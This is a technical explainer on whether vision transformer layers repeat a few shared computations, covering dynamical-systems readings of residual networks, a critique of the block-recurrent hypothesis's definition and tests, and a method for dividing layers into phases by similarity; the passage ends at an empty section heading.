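# Recurrent block structure in vision transformers: reading depth as a dynamical system

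## Vision transformers and the idea of depth as repeated computation

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of vectors. It passes the sequence through a stack of layers, typically twelve to forty, which have the same architecture but separately learned weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, borrowing it from language models, and it has since become a standard backbone for classifying images, segmenting them and estimating scene depth.

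Layers with the same structure may or may not perform the same computation. A twelve-layer network might perform twelve different operations, or it might perform two or three and repeat each of them several times. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue that trained vision transformers are close to the repeating kind, a claim they call the block-recurrent hypothesis. If it holds, processing an image through the network resembles repeatedly applying one rule to its own output. Mathematicians call such processes dynamical systems and have many methods for studying them.

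### From an image to a sequence of tokens

The network first cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. A linear map called the patch encoder turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the widely used "Base" size (ViT-B). The network then adds a positional embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image, to produce a patch token.

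A vision transformer also processes a CLS (short for "class") token alongside the patch tokens. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information about the whole picture as it passes through the layers. In the standard pipeline described in *Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers* (Gruszczynski, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026), the final classifier takes only this token as input. Many recent models add a few register tokens, which also start as learned vectors and correspond to no part of the image. Darcet and colleagues proposed them in 2023 after finding that large vision transformers were overwriting some background patches with global information, which degraded the feature maps. With registers, the model can store that information in them instead.

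A layer updates all the tokens in two moves. Self-attention lets tokens exchange information: each token computes a weighted average over vectors derived from all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. A feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Each move adds its result to what was already there, through a residual connection. Writing $x_l$ for the full set of tokens entering layer $l$, and LN for layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard mean and spread:

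$$u_l = x_l + \mathrm{Att}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)), \qquad x_{l+1} = u_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{LN}(u_l)).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a single update,

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l),$$

where $F_l(x) = \mathrm{Att}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Att}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x))))$.

A layer's output has the same shape as its input, so any layer could be applied to its own output or to another layer's, and the computation would still be well defined. Because $F_l$ is an increment, the formula has the form of a rule for updating a state from one time step to the next, with the layer number $l$ in place of time.

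### State, map and attractor

The state of a dynamical system is all the information its update rule uses to compute the next step. For a vision transformer, that is the whole set of tokens, which in a ViT-B with four registers is 261 vectors of 768 numbers. The sequence of states from the first layer to the last is a trajectory. People also speak of a single token's trajectory for convenience, but one token is not a complete state because attention couples it to all the others. The same CLS vector can therefore move in different directions in two images whose patches differ.

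A simple map on numbers illustrates the remaining terms. Under the rule $x \to 0.5x + 1$, starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, while starting from 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, which is a fixed point because the rule leaves it unchanged, and an attractor because nearby trajectories move towards it. The rule is a contraction because it shrinks the gap between any two starting values, in this case by half at each step. In residual form the rule is $x \to x + (1 - 0.5x)$, and the increment $1 - 0.5x$ is zero only at the fixed point. A fixed point need not be an attractor. The rule $x \to 1.5x - 1$ also leaves 2 unchanged, but starting from 2.1 it gives 2.15 and then 2.225, moving away from 2.

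All these rules are autonomous because they depend on the current value and not on the step number. The rule $x \to 0.5x + l$, where $l$ counts the steps from zero, is non-autonomous. Starting from 0, it gives 0, 1, 2.5, 4.25 and keeps increasing. It has no fixed point, yet it halves the gap between any two trajectories at every step, so trajectories drawing together does not prove that they are approaching a fixed point. An ordinary vision transformer is non-autonomous because each layer has its own weights. A network that applies one shared block throughout is autonomous, unless the block also takes the step number as input.

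Attractors describe what happens after many steps, but a ViT-B has only twelve blocks. A map that halves the distance between states at each step shrinks it about four-thousandfold over twelve steps, while one that multiplies it by 0.95 leaves more than half of it, so a claim that a network contracts needs to include the rate. An autonomous map that contracts everywhere would also be useless for recognition, because it sends every starting point to the same place, and a cat and a truck would end up with the same representation. A network that both settles down and keeps classes apart needs several attractors, each with its own basin of starting points. For example, under the map $x \to \tanh(2x)$, positive starting points converge to about 0.96 and negative ones to about −0.96.

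### Iterative readings of residual networks

Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the residual update in 2015, before the vision transformer existed, for residual networks (ResNets), which are image classifiers made of convolutions instead of attention. Residual connections made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers, and the trained networks kept working surprisingly well when blocks were removed or reordered. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) took a 110-layer ResNet trained on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset and deleted one of its 54 residual blocks at a time, without retraining. Error barely changed, except at the blocks that reduce the image resolution, where it rose modestly. When they deleted any layer of VGG, an older design without residual connections, accuracy fell to chance. Error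 in the ResNet also rose only gradually as they swapped more pairs of blocks.

In their explanation, an input can pass through each block or skip it, so $n$ blocks offer $2^n$ routes from input to output, and deleting a block removes only half of them. Most routes through the 110-layer network are about 55 layers long, but Veit and colleagues found that most of the training gradient comes through routes of 10 to 34 layers. They therefore compare the network to an ensemble, a group of shallow networks whose outputs are added together. The comparison is loose in one respect, because the second block receives $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ as a single input, and its response splits into separate contributions from the two terms only if the block is linear.

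Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, thought the ensemble account left something out, namely how a block can still do its work when its input has changed. They proposed that consecutive blocks keep refining an estimate of the same features. The first block in a group makes a rough guess and the later ones improve it, so losing one costs a little precision and no more. Formally, if $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$ and $A_i$ is the value it is converging to, then the average error over images should be zero at every block in the group:

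$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0.$$

Each block's increment must therefore also average zero. Greff and colleagues tested this prediction on 5,000 validation images with a 50-layer ResNet. The mean error stayed near zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage, which has three blocks, underestimated the final values.

This is suggestive but not a strong test. Increments can average zero over a dataset while having almost any effect on individual images, and the authors themselves note that batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets, makes a zero mean likely. The target $A_i$ also cannot be observed directly. If the last output of a stage is used in its place, even a random walk would show a shrinking spread, because the spread is measured from the walk's own endpoint.

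In a ResNet, the groups of layers are visible in the architecture. Greff and colleagues place the change between levels of representation where the network changes the size of its feature maps. A standard vision transformer has no such size changes, since every layer works at the same width on the same number of tokens. If its layers fall into groups, the boundaries have to come from the learned weights, and the analyst has to find them by measurement.

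Liao and Poggio (2016) took the idea more literally in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*. They observed that a ResNet whose blocks all share one set of weights is exactly a recurrent network unrolled over time, with a single block whose output feeds back into it. They called a shared-weight ResNet time-invariant and an ordinary one time-variant, which matches the distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous maps. Their motive was partly biological. The ventral stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects, has about half a dozen areas, while the deepest ResNets had 1,202 layers. Recurrent connections inside each area could account for the difference, since a few areas looping for several steps amount to a deep feedforward network. Liao and Poggio conjectured that very deep networks work well because they imitate such loops.

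On CIFAR-10, sharing weights across steps preserved most of the performance, and a recurrent network with two interacting states and shared weights beat ordinary ResNets that had more parameters. Performance generally fell when the steps also shared batch normalisation statistics. Liao and Poggio restored it by computing those statistics separately for each step, although strictly this makes the rule depend on the step number again. Similarly, Jacobs and colleagues report that their weight-shared models improve when each block receives a learned signal for the layer it replaces.

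A shared-weight network that performs well shows that repeated computation is enough for the task, but not whether a network free to use different weights at every layer would end up repeating computation anyway. The block-recurrent hypothesis is about networks with this freedom.

### When layers approximate a differential equation

The same update also has a reading in continuous time. A differential equation $dx/dt = f(x, t)$ specifies a velocity at every point, and the simplest way to follow its solution on a computer is Euler's method, which takes a short straight step in the direction of the current velocity:

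$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,f(x_n, t_n).$$

With step size $h = 1$ this is the residual update. Weinan E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, wrote residual networks in this form and suggested designing learning systems as continuous flows from the start. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, built such a system. Instead of stacking layers, they trained a network to output the velocity and used a standard numerical solver to compute the steps. On handwritten digits their model had a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a small ResNet, with roughly a third of the parameters. This result shows that a continuous model can learn a simple task, but it is little evidence about whether a stack of layers trained in the ordinary way follows a smooth flow.

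Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, used the correspondence to study when small differences in the input grow, shrink or persist through the layers. This depends on the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the velocity's Jacobian matrix, which describe how fast the flow stretches, shrinks or rotates small displacements. The layered version is stable if $|1 + h\lambda| \le 1$ for every eigenvalue, and the continuous argument also requires the weights to change slowly with depth.

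Haber and Ruthotto illustrated this with two-dimensional networks of ten identical layers and $h = 0.1$. The trajectories diverge when both eigenvalues are 2 and collapse towards the origin when both are −2. They count the collapse as a failure too, because the network loses the differences between its inputs, which makes learning ill-posed. When the eigenvalues are $\pm i$, the points rotate, and the distances between them are preserved exactly by the differential equation but only approximately by the layers. Each layer multiplies distances by $|1 + 0.1i|$, which is about 1.005, so ten layers increase them by about 5%.

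How large can the difference become in general? A precise answer comes from Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* They consider networks with $N$ layers in which each increment carries a factor $1/N$, so that steps shrink as depth grows. They then draw a smooth curve through the layers to obtain a differential equation, and bound the distance between the network's states and the solution by

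$$\frac{e^{L}-1}{2L}\cdot\frac{C_N}{N}.$$

The constant $L$ limits how sharply the velocity can vary from one state to another. $C_N$ measures how quickly the velocity changes along the flow, and it includes $N$ times the difference between neighbouring layers. If that difference stays fixed however deep the network is, $C_N$ grows linearly with $N$ and the bound never falls. Small steps are therefore not enough on their own, and neighbouring layers must also become more alike as the network deepens, with differences of order $1/N$.

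Their counterexample can be checked by hand. The weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each of the $N$ layers adds its squared weight divided by $N$. Every layer therefore adds $1/N$, and a network that starts at 0 ends at 1. Interpolating the weights gives a differential equation whose weight passes through zero between each pair of layers, so its solution ends at 1/3. The gap of 2/3 is the same at any depth. Interpolating the layers' outputs instead gives a constant velocity of 1, and the solution matches the network exactly. The differential equation behind a network therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of interpolation, and a claim that a network follows one should state which.

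Sander and colleagues prove that training produces the required smoothness by itself in networks with linear increments, provided that neighbouring weights start out within order $1/N$ of each other and the initial loss is small. The weights then stay close throughout training, and the network approaches a differential equation at rate $1/N$. They leave the nonlinear case open, but in one of their examples, a 300-layer network trained to compute $-x^2/2$ developed trajectories that cross, which solutions of a differential equation of this kind cannot do.

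They also ran a test on ImageNet. If the layers take small enough steps, one can run the network approximately backwards from its output to recover the intermediate states and compute gradients, without having stored those states. Training a ResNet-101 from scratch failed when they used this method in its longest stage, which has 23 blocks. Training worked when they first trained a network with tied weights, copied those weights into a much deeper one with 100 blocks per stage and then let the copies diverge, which raised accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%. The failure is evidence that steps at ordinary depth are too large, but it is not evidence about smoothness, because the error bound for running backwards depends on the size of the steps and not on how similar neighbouring layers are.

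Vision transformers are further from the limit in one way, since the standard design has no $1/N$ factor and often only twelve layers. Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, show that a transformer layer whose attention and feed-forward increments are both multiplied by $h$ agrees with an Euler step up to an error of order $h^2$. Their proof omits layer normalisation and assumes the layers are samples from functions that stay fixed as $h$ shrinks. An actual layer has $h = 1$, so the $h^2$ bound does not guarantee that the error is small.

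Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the error is a defect. In *IIET*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) treat a transformer's residual connections as a low-order approximation whose truncation error limits precision, and they obtain better language models by replacing the Euler step with a more elaborate one. E had earlier cautioned that numerical accuracy is not the main concern, since the aim is to represent data, not to solve an equation. E's view seems right for a network that is already trained, because the optimiser adjusted the layers themselves and there is no true solution that they approximate.

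The discrete description does not depend on these conditions. The update $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$ is exact for any vision transformer at any depth, and fixed points, attractors and contraction can be defined for it directly. The block-recurrent hypothesis needs only this discrete form. It predicts that the update rule stays the same for several layers and then changes abruptly, whereas the continuous limit requires the rule to change slowly across all layers.

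### Models and benchmarks

Most of the evidence on vision transformers in this area comes from three families of pretrained models. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, is trained without labels to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on different views of the same image. DINOv3, its 2025 successor, extends this approach to a model of about seven billion parameters, which is then used to train smaller ones. DeiT III, from Touvron, Cord and Jégou in 2022, is a recipe for training vision transformers with class labels, so its models serve as a comparison for the label-free ones.

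Researchers usually compare such models by freezing them and training a linear probe, a single linear layer that reads the frozen features, on each of three benchmarks:

- ImageNet-1k asks for the correct one of 1,000 object categories, and the score is the percentage of images for which the top guess is right.
- ADE20k asks for a category for every pixel. For each category one divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in either. The average over categories is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), given here as a percentage.
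- NYUv2 asks for the distance to every point in photographs of indoor scenes. The score is the root mean squared error in metres, so lower is better.

Jacobs and colleagues give linear-probe results for two sizes of DINOv2, both with twelve layers.

| Model | ImageNet-1k accuracy (%) | ADE20k mIoU (%) | NYUv2 error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

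ViT-S has about a quarter of the parameters of ViT-B and scores 3.6 points lower on ImageNet and 2.9 points lower on ADE20k. A simplified copy of ViT-B that loses as many points on either benchmark performs only as well there as ViT-S.

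## Stating the recurrence hypothesis so that it can be tested

"The network repeats a few operations" can mean several things, some of which are true of almost any residual network. Jacobs and colleagues formally define the block-recurrent hypothesis (BRH), but an analyst has to repair their definition before using it as a test.

### The definition and its conditions

Take a trained vision transformer with $L$ layers, and write $f_\ell(x)$ for the full set of tokens after layer $\ell$ when the input is the image $x$. The network meets the hypothesis with tolerance $\varepsilon$ (the $\varepsilon$-BRH) when one can find, for each depth $\ell$, a number $k$ much smaller than $\ell$, shared blocks $B_1, \dots, B_k$ and repetition counts $n_1, \dots, n_k$ with sum $\ell$ such that

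$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\| f_\ell(x) - (B_k^{(n_k)} \circ \cdots \circ B_1^{(n_1)})(x) \big\|_F \le \varepsilon,$$

and the approximation costs as much to compute as the original. Here $B_j^{(n_j)}$ means block $j$ applied $n_j$ times in a row with the same weights, and $B_1$ runs first. The blocks start from the output of the patch encoder, although the formula writes $x$ for short. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the average runs over natural images. For the twelve-layer DINOv2 ViT-B and $k=3$, Jacobs and colleagues use the schedule 7, 3, 2: the first block produces states 1 to 7, the second states 8 to 10 and the third states 11 and 12.

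Each condition rules out a way to satisfy the inequality without real repetition. If $k$ could equal $L$, each block could copy one layer. If only the last state had to match, one block could do nearly all the computation and the others almost none, so Jacobs and colleagues require a match at every depth. Each block must also run in one unbroken stretch, so a network that alternated between two operations would fail with $k=2$, even though it reused both.

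The hypothesis is empty without the limit on computation. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove that a single looped layer can compute the same output as any language transformer with bounded activations. If the original has $R$ distinct layers, the looped layer needs about $R$ times as many attention heads and a feed-forward network about $R$ times as wide. Those sizes suggest that it holds all the original layers side by side and switches between them. For a twelve-layer network, each pass would take roughly twelve times as much computation as an ordinary layer. In an earlier draft, Jacobs and colleagues required only comparable runtime and left the choice of norm open; they specified both in the later version.

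Restatements of the hypothesis can omit these conditions. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (Tomar, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis separately for each phase. The shared block starts each phase from the original network's state, and only the block's state at the end of the phase matters. Errors therefore cannot build up from one phase to the next, and the block's intermediate states within a phase are unconstrained.

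### Where the definition needs repair

The original wording puts "for any $\ell$" before "there exist", which literally allows a different set of blocks for every depth. The blocks that reproduce state 12 then need not produce anything like state 6 along the way. Jacobs and colleagues clearly intend a single set, since they describe the blocks as reproducing the whole trajectory and train them that way. The condition $k \ll \ell$ also cannot hold for early layers, because no positive whole number is much smaller than 1 or 2. The hypothesis should require $k \ll L$, with one set of blocks and one schedule for all depths.

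Even $k \ll L$ holds only loosely for a twelve-layer network. With $k=3$ the average block runs four times, and under the 7, 3, 2 schedule the last block runs only twice, so a single repetition is the only evidence that the final phase is recurrent. A block that runs once is an ordinary layer and provides no evidence of recurrence. Reporting the whole schedule is therefore more informative than reporting $k$ alone.

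The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is an absolute distance, but the states grow with depth. Tomar and colleagues measured patch-token norms over 50,000 ImageNet images and found that in DINOv3 they increase 63-fold from the first layer to the last. If the norm is 1 after the first layer and 63 after the last, then with $\varepsilon = 1$ a surrogate could pass at the first layer by outputting all zeros, while at the last layer its error could be at most 1.6% of the norm. The distance also grows with the number of tokens. An image of 518 by 518 pixels has 1,369 patches instead of 256, so the same error per patch gives a distance 2.3 times as large. Since a ViT-B with registers has 256 patch tokens and only one CLS token, a surrogate could also get the CLS token, which classifiers depend on, badly wrong with little effect on the total distance.

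Jacobs and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between their surrogate's states and DINOv2's is mostly above 0.7, but they do not set a value of $\varepsilon$ that would count as success. The similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. When two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the distance between them is still 77% of that length. Neighbouring states in a residual network are also already similar, so a block that returned its input unchanged could score well too.

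Dividing the error by the norm of the state would correct for growth with depth, but it would still reward copying. A better denominator is the distance that the network has moved since the phase began:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x \|f_\ell(x) - \hat f_\ell(x)\|_F}{\mathbb{E}_x \|f_\ell(x) - f_s(x)\|_F}.$$

Here $\hat f_\ell$ is the surrogate's state, computed from its own earlier outputs, and $s$ is the last layer before the current phase, or the patch encoder for the first phase. A surrogate that only copies $f_s$ has $r_\ell = 1$, and a perfect surrogate has $r_\ell = 0$. The hypothesis is then that $r_\ell$ stays below a stated threshold at every layer. Computing $r_\ell$ separately for CLS, register and patch tokens prevents the patch tokens from masking errors on the other two types.

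### Four claims that are easy to run together

The weakest claim is that the layers within a phase produce similar states. A matrix of similarities between layer outputs can establish this. Tomar and colleagues argue that small residual updates naturally produce this pattern, whether or not anything repeats, and they call recurrence "an overly specific interpretation" of it.

The BRH further claims that a shared block can be trained to reproduce the states, which does not follow from their similarity. Suppose a token moves from (100, 0) to (100, 1), back to (100, 0), and then to (100, −1). All four states point in nearly the same direction, with cosines above 0.999, but no shared block that takes only the current state as input can reproduce them, because it would have to send (100, 0) to two different places. With a tolerance of 1 or more, however, a block that copies its input passes the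 test. Reproducibility is therefore a separate claim from similarity only when the tolerance is smaller than the movement inside a phase. The evidence for it is a surrogate that runs on its own outputs, on images it was not trained on, and clearly beats copying.

One repeated block can reproduce several layers even when those layers compute substantially different functions. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first layer computes $x+1$, and the second computes $2x$. Applying the single block $x + \max(1, x)$ twice reproduces both steps exactly, because it adds 1 to states below 1 and doubles states above 1. The two layers still differ, since an input of 0.5 gives 1.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The surrogate works because the two layers receive states from separate ranges, so the state determines which step to apply.

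Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues observed something similar in bViT, a vision transformer they trained with one shared block and no step number (*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, 2026). They synthesised images that most strongly activate particular neurons in the block. The same neurons responded most strongly to simple textures at early steps and to more structured patterns at later steps, so a block with fixed weights can compute different features at different depths.

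To compare layers as functions, one has to give them the same input. Tomar and colleagues define "functional redundancy" through the distance between $g_a(f_{a-1}(x))$ and $g_b(f_{b-1}(x))$, where $g_\ell$ is the function layer $\ell$ computes and $f_\ell(x)$ is the state after that layer. But each layer receives its own usual input, so the two expressions equal $f_a(x)$ and $f_b(x)$, and the measure is of state similarity. A functional test would compare $g_a(h)$ with $g_b(h)$ on the same state $h$. It should subtract $h$ from both outputs before comparing them, because the residual connection passes $h$ through and makes the outputs look alike whatever the layers add.

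Swapping layers is another way to test this. Jacobs and colleagues replaced up to three layers of DINOv2 ViT-B with other layers and found that accuracy held up when the replacements came from the same phase and collapsed when they came from a different one. This is more direct evidence about the original layers than a surrogate can give. The test still needs a control in which the layer is deleted, because residual networks often tolerate deletion, as Veit and colleagues showed for ResNets. If deleting a layer does as little harm as replacing it with a neighbour, the swap shows that the layer contributed little, not that the neighbour made the same contribution. Jacobs and colleagues write that vision transformers "iteratively reuse a compact set of algorithmic primitives", which is a claim about the original layers and goes beyond the formal definition.

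The last claim, that trajectories approach attractors, does not follow even when all the layers are identical. For example, iterating the map $x \to x+1$ never converges. A trained example is the vision transformer of Gruszczynski and colleagues, which applies one shared block twelve times without a step number as input. Its accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was 65.8% after the twelve steps it was trained for, but 2.9% after 60. This drop shows that the useful representation at step 12 was not an attractor, though the states might still have settled somewhere the classifier could not label them correctly.

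To show that an attractor exists, the analyst has to run the map beyond its usual depth from several starting points and check that the states converge. An ordinary 12-layer vision transformer has no further layers to run, so the analyst must repeat a layer or use a surrogate, and the result describes that constructed map. If the norms of the states keep growing, only their directions can converge.

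Each of these claims requires more evidence than the one before, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, a block that rotates its input by 90 degrees at every step is perfectly recurrent, even though consecutive states have a cosine similarity of zero. Low similarity between consecutive states therefore does not refute recurrence.

### What changes when a block receives its step number

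In the definition, a block takes only the current state as input. If it also receives the layer number, so that $\hat f_\ell = B(\hat f_{\ell-1}, \ell)$, the map is non-autonomous. Including the layer number in the state formally restores autonomy, since $(x, \ell)$ then maps to $(B(x,\ell), \ell+1)$. However, this enlarged state can never reach a fixed point, because $\ell$ always increases.

If the block can use the step number $\ell$ without restriction, every network satisfies the hypothesis with $k=1$ and zero error, because $B$ can store the weights of all $L$ layers and use $\ell$ to look up the right set. The amount of computation is also unchanged, since each step uses only one layer's weights. Even without a step number as input, a surrogate with several blocks is autonomous only within a phase, because the switch from one block to the next depends on the number of steps taken.

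Real models lie between these extremes. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, built reViT, which applies one module at every step. All steps share the attention weights, but the feed-forward weights at step $t$ are a weighted average of $E$ stored sets,

$$\bar W_t = \sum_{e=1}^{E} g_{t,e} W_e,$$

where the coefficients $g_{t,e}$ depend only on the step's relative depth. Trained on ImageNet at Base size, the model reached 76.4% with $E=1$, 81.9% with $E=2$ and 83.0% with $E=4$, against 82.8% for an ordinary DeiT III. Bulat and colleagues list it as $k=1$, alongside $E$ and the parameter count. They also point out that at a fixed depth one can compute the averages once and store an ordinary stack with a different feed-forward network in each layer. On its own, $k=1$ would make this model look as recurrent as bViT.

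One way to report the difference is to count step-specific parameters, those the network would not need without the step number. Dividing this count by the number of parameters that sharing removes, $(L-k)P$ for layers of $P$ parameters each, gives 0% for an autonomous block and 100% for an ordinary stack. A ViT-B layer has about 7.1 million parameters. The counts below follow from the published architectures. Raptor, the surrogate of Jacobs and colleagues, uses the step number to rescale its features.

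| Network (Base size) | $k$ | What the step number changes | Step-specific parameters | Share of parameters removed by sharing | Gain on ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bViT | 1 | nothing | 0 | 0% | – |
| bViT with step embeddings | 1 | a vector added to every token | 9,216 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Raptor | 3 | scales on the features | about 120,000 | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| reViT, $E=4$ | 1 | feed-forward weights | 14.2 million | 18% | 6.6 |
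| Ordinary ViT as one block | 1 | all weights | 78 million | 100% | – |

The gains are only roughly comparable, because Raptor learns to copy a teacher while the other models learn from labels, and Raptor's figure comes from an intermediate stage of training.

The count has to include everything that depends on the step, directly or indirectly. In reViT, the small network that takes the depth as input has only 100 parameters when $E=4$, but it controls how 18.9 million feed-forward parameters are mixed. A low count does not guarantee a small effect. Byra and colleagues froze a trained bViT and adapted it to eight new datasets by training only a classifier and about 9,000 step-specific parameters. Mean accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 80.3% when they trained only the classifier. The analyst should therefore report the count with an ablation, retraining the model without the step number and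 measuring the change in both accuracy and $r_\ell$.

A step number may help a shared block partly by letting it correct the norm of each token. Layer normalisation removes a token's length before attention and the feed-forward network process it. Once the token's direction settles, a shared block therefore adds roughly the same vector at each step, and the norm grows by a constant amount. Tomar and colleagues found exponential norm growth in the later layers of the natural-image models they studied, though not in their histopathology models, and a shared block could not easily match that growth. A surrogate with one learned scale per step (twelve numbers) would show how much of the gain from step numbers comes from correcting the norm and how much requires a different computation.

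### What to fix before measuring

- **Model:** one network and checkpoint for every claim. Jacobs and colleagues fitted their large-scale surrogates to DINOv2 ViT-B but measured most token trajectories in the much larger DINOv2-Giant.
- **Data:** the image distribution and resolution, with separate images for finding phases, training the surrogate and measuring its error.
- **States:** which layers and token types to compare, and whether before or after the final normalisation. Matching only the last layer does not test the BRH.
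- **Number of blocks:** $k$, the full schedule $n_1, \dots, n_k$, and the architecture and cost of each block.
- **Error measure:** the formula, the threshold for success and the score that copying would achieve.
- **Step dependence:** what the block may do with the step number, how many parameters this adds, and a version trained without it.

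## Measuring layer similarity and dividing depth into phases

To find phases, an analyst measures how similar the outputs of every pair of layers are, then runs an algorithm that divides the layers into contiguous groups. The algorithm returns groups even for a network that has no phases, so the analyst has to compare its output with the output for such a network, which can be calculated.

### The similarity matrix

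Jacobs and colleagues compare each token at layer $l$ with the same token at layer $m$, and average the cosine similarity over tokens and images:

$$S_{lm} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\frac{\langle x_l^t,\, x_m^t\rangle}{\|x_l^t\|\,\|x_m^t\|}\right].$$

Here $x_l^t$ is token $t$ after layer $l$. The matrix, plotted as an image, has squares of high similarity along its diagonal in vision transformers of many sizes, trained with many methods. Tomar and colleagues found the same pattern in DINOv2, DINOv3 and DeiT III.

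Residual connections keep all the layers' outputs in the same coordinates, so comparing them directly makes sense. But the cosine does not subtract the mean token, so anything all tokens share raises it. Suppose a vector shared by every token accounts for 80% of the squared length at two layers, and the remaining parts are unrelated. The similarity is then 0.8, although the layers have nothing image-specific in common. Subtracting each layer's mean token before computing the cosine removes this effect.

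Averaging can also create phases that no single image has. Suppose half the images change abruptly after layer 4 and the other half after layer 8, and that similarity is 1 between layers on the same side of the change and 0 between layers on opposite sides. In the averaged matrix, layers 5–8 then have similarity 0.5 to both the earlier and the later layers, so the matrix shows three phases even though each image has two. The same can happen when token types change at different depths. The CLS token barely affects the average, so it needs its own matrix.

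The main alternative measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. It compares the relations between images at one layer with the relations between the same images at another. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' representations, with one row per image and the mean subtracted from every column, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

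CKA stays at 1 if a layer rotates all the vectors together, rescales them or adds the same vector to each. It therefore suits comparisons between separately trained networks, whose coordinates do not correspond. Rescaling also leaves cosine similarity unchanged, but the other two operations can lower it. Cosine similarity is more relevant to the block-recurrent hypothesis, because a surrogate has to reproduce the states themselves and not a rotated version of them.

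Raghu and colleagues used CKA in 2021 to compare vision transformers with ResNets, and found that the transformers' representations were much more uniform across depth. This is compatible with the blocks in the cosine matrices, because a layer that shifts every token by the same vector can create a boundary in cosine similarity that does not appear in CKA.

A few images with long centred vectors can dominate CKA. The length of each image's vector enters the squared norm $\|X^\top X\|_F^2$ at the fourth power, so an image whose vector is ten times as long as the others' contributes as much through its own diagonal entry as 10,000 ordinary images do through theirs. In 2022 Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced large blocks in the CKA matrices of convolutional networks to a small group of such images. The images in the group shared a simple property such as background colour, and networks trained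 from different random seeds had different groups. The cosine avoids this problem because it gives every token the same weight whatever its length. A boundary that appears in the cosine, the centred cosine and CKA is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

### The contiguous max-cut algorithm

Given the matrix and a number of phases $k$, Jacobs and colleagues look for the division into $k$ contiguous segments with the highest total score. A segment from layer $i$ to layer $j$ contains $n = j-i+1$ layers, and its score is the mean of the corresponding square of the matrix, diagonal included:

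$$g(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{sum}(i,j)}{n^2}, \qquad \mathrm{sum}(i,j) = \sum_{p=i}^{j}\sum_{q=i}^{j} S_{pq}.$$

To avoid adding up the same entries repeatedly, the algorithm first builds a table of prefix sums, in which $P_{r,c}$ is the total of the first $r$ rows and $c$ columns. Any segment then needs only four entries from the table:

$$\mathrm{sum}(i,j) = P_{j,j} - P_{i-1,j} - P_{j,i-1} + P_{i-1,i-1}.$$

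The two subtracted terms both include the top-left corner, so the last term adds it back once.

Dynamic programming then builds long divisions out of shorter ones. Let $D(t,j)$ be the best score for dividing layers 1 to $j$ into $t$ segments, each with at least $m$ layers. With one segment there is nothing to choose, so $D(1,j) = g(1,j)$. For more segments the algorithm tries every position $i$ for the last cut:

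$$D(t,j) = \max_{(t-1)m \,\le\, i \,\le\, j-m} \big[\, D(t-1,i) + g(i+1,j) \,\big].$$

The algorithm records the best $i$ at each step. After computing $D(k,L)$, it follows these records backwards to recover the boundaries. The running time grows as $kL^2$.

A twelve-layer network is small enough to score every possible division without the dynamic programme. With a minimum segment length of 2, there are 9 ways to divide it into two segments, 28 into three and 35 into four. Scoring them all also shows how close the second-best division is to the best, which the dynamic programme alone does not return.

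Jacobs and colleagues describe maximising similarity within segments as equivalent to minimising similarity between them. The two are equivalent for the raw sums, because the matrix has a fixed total, but not after each sum is divided by $n^2$. The example below includes a case where the two criteria choose different cuts.

### A network with no phases

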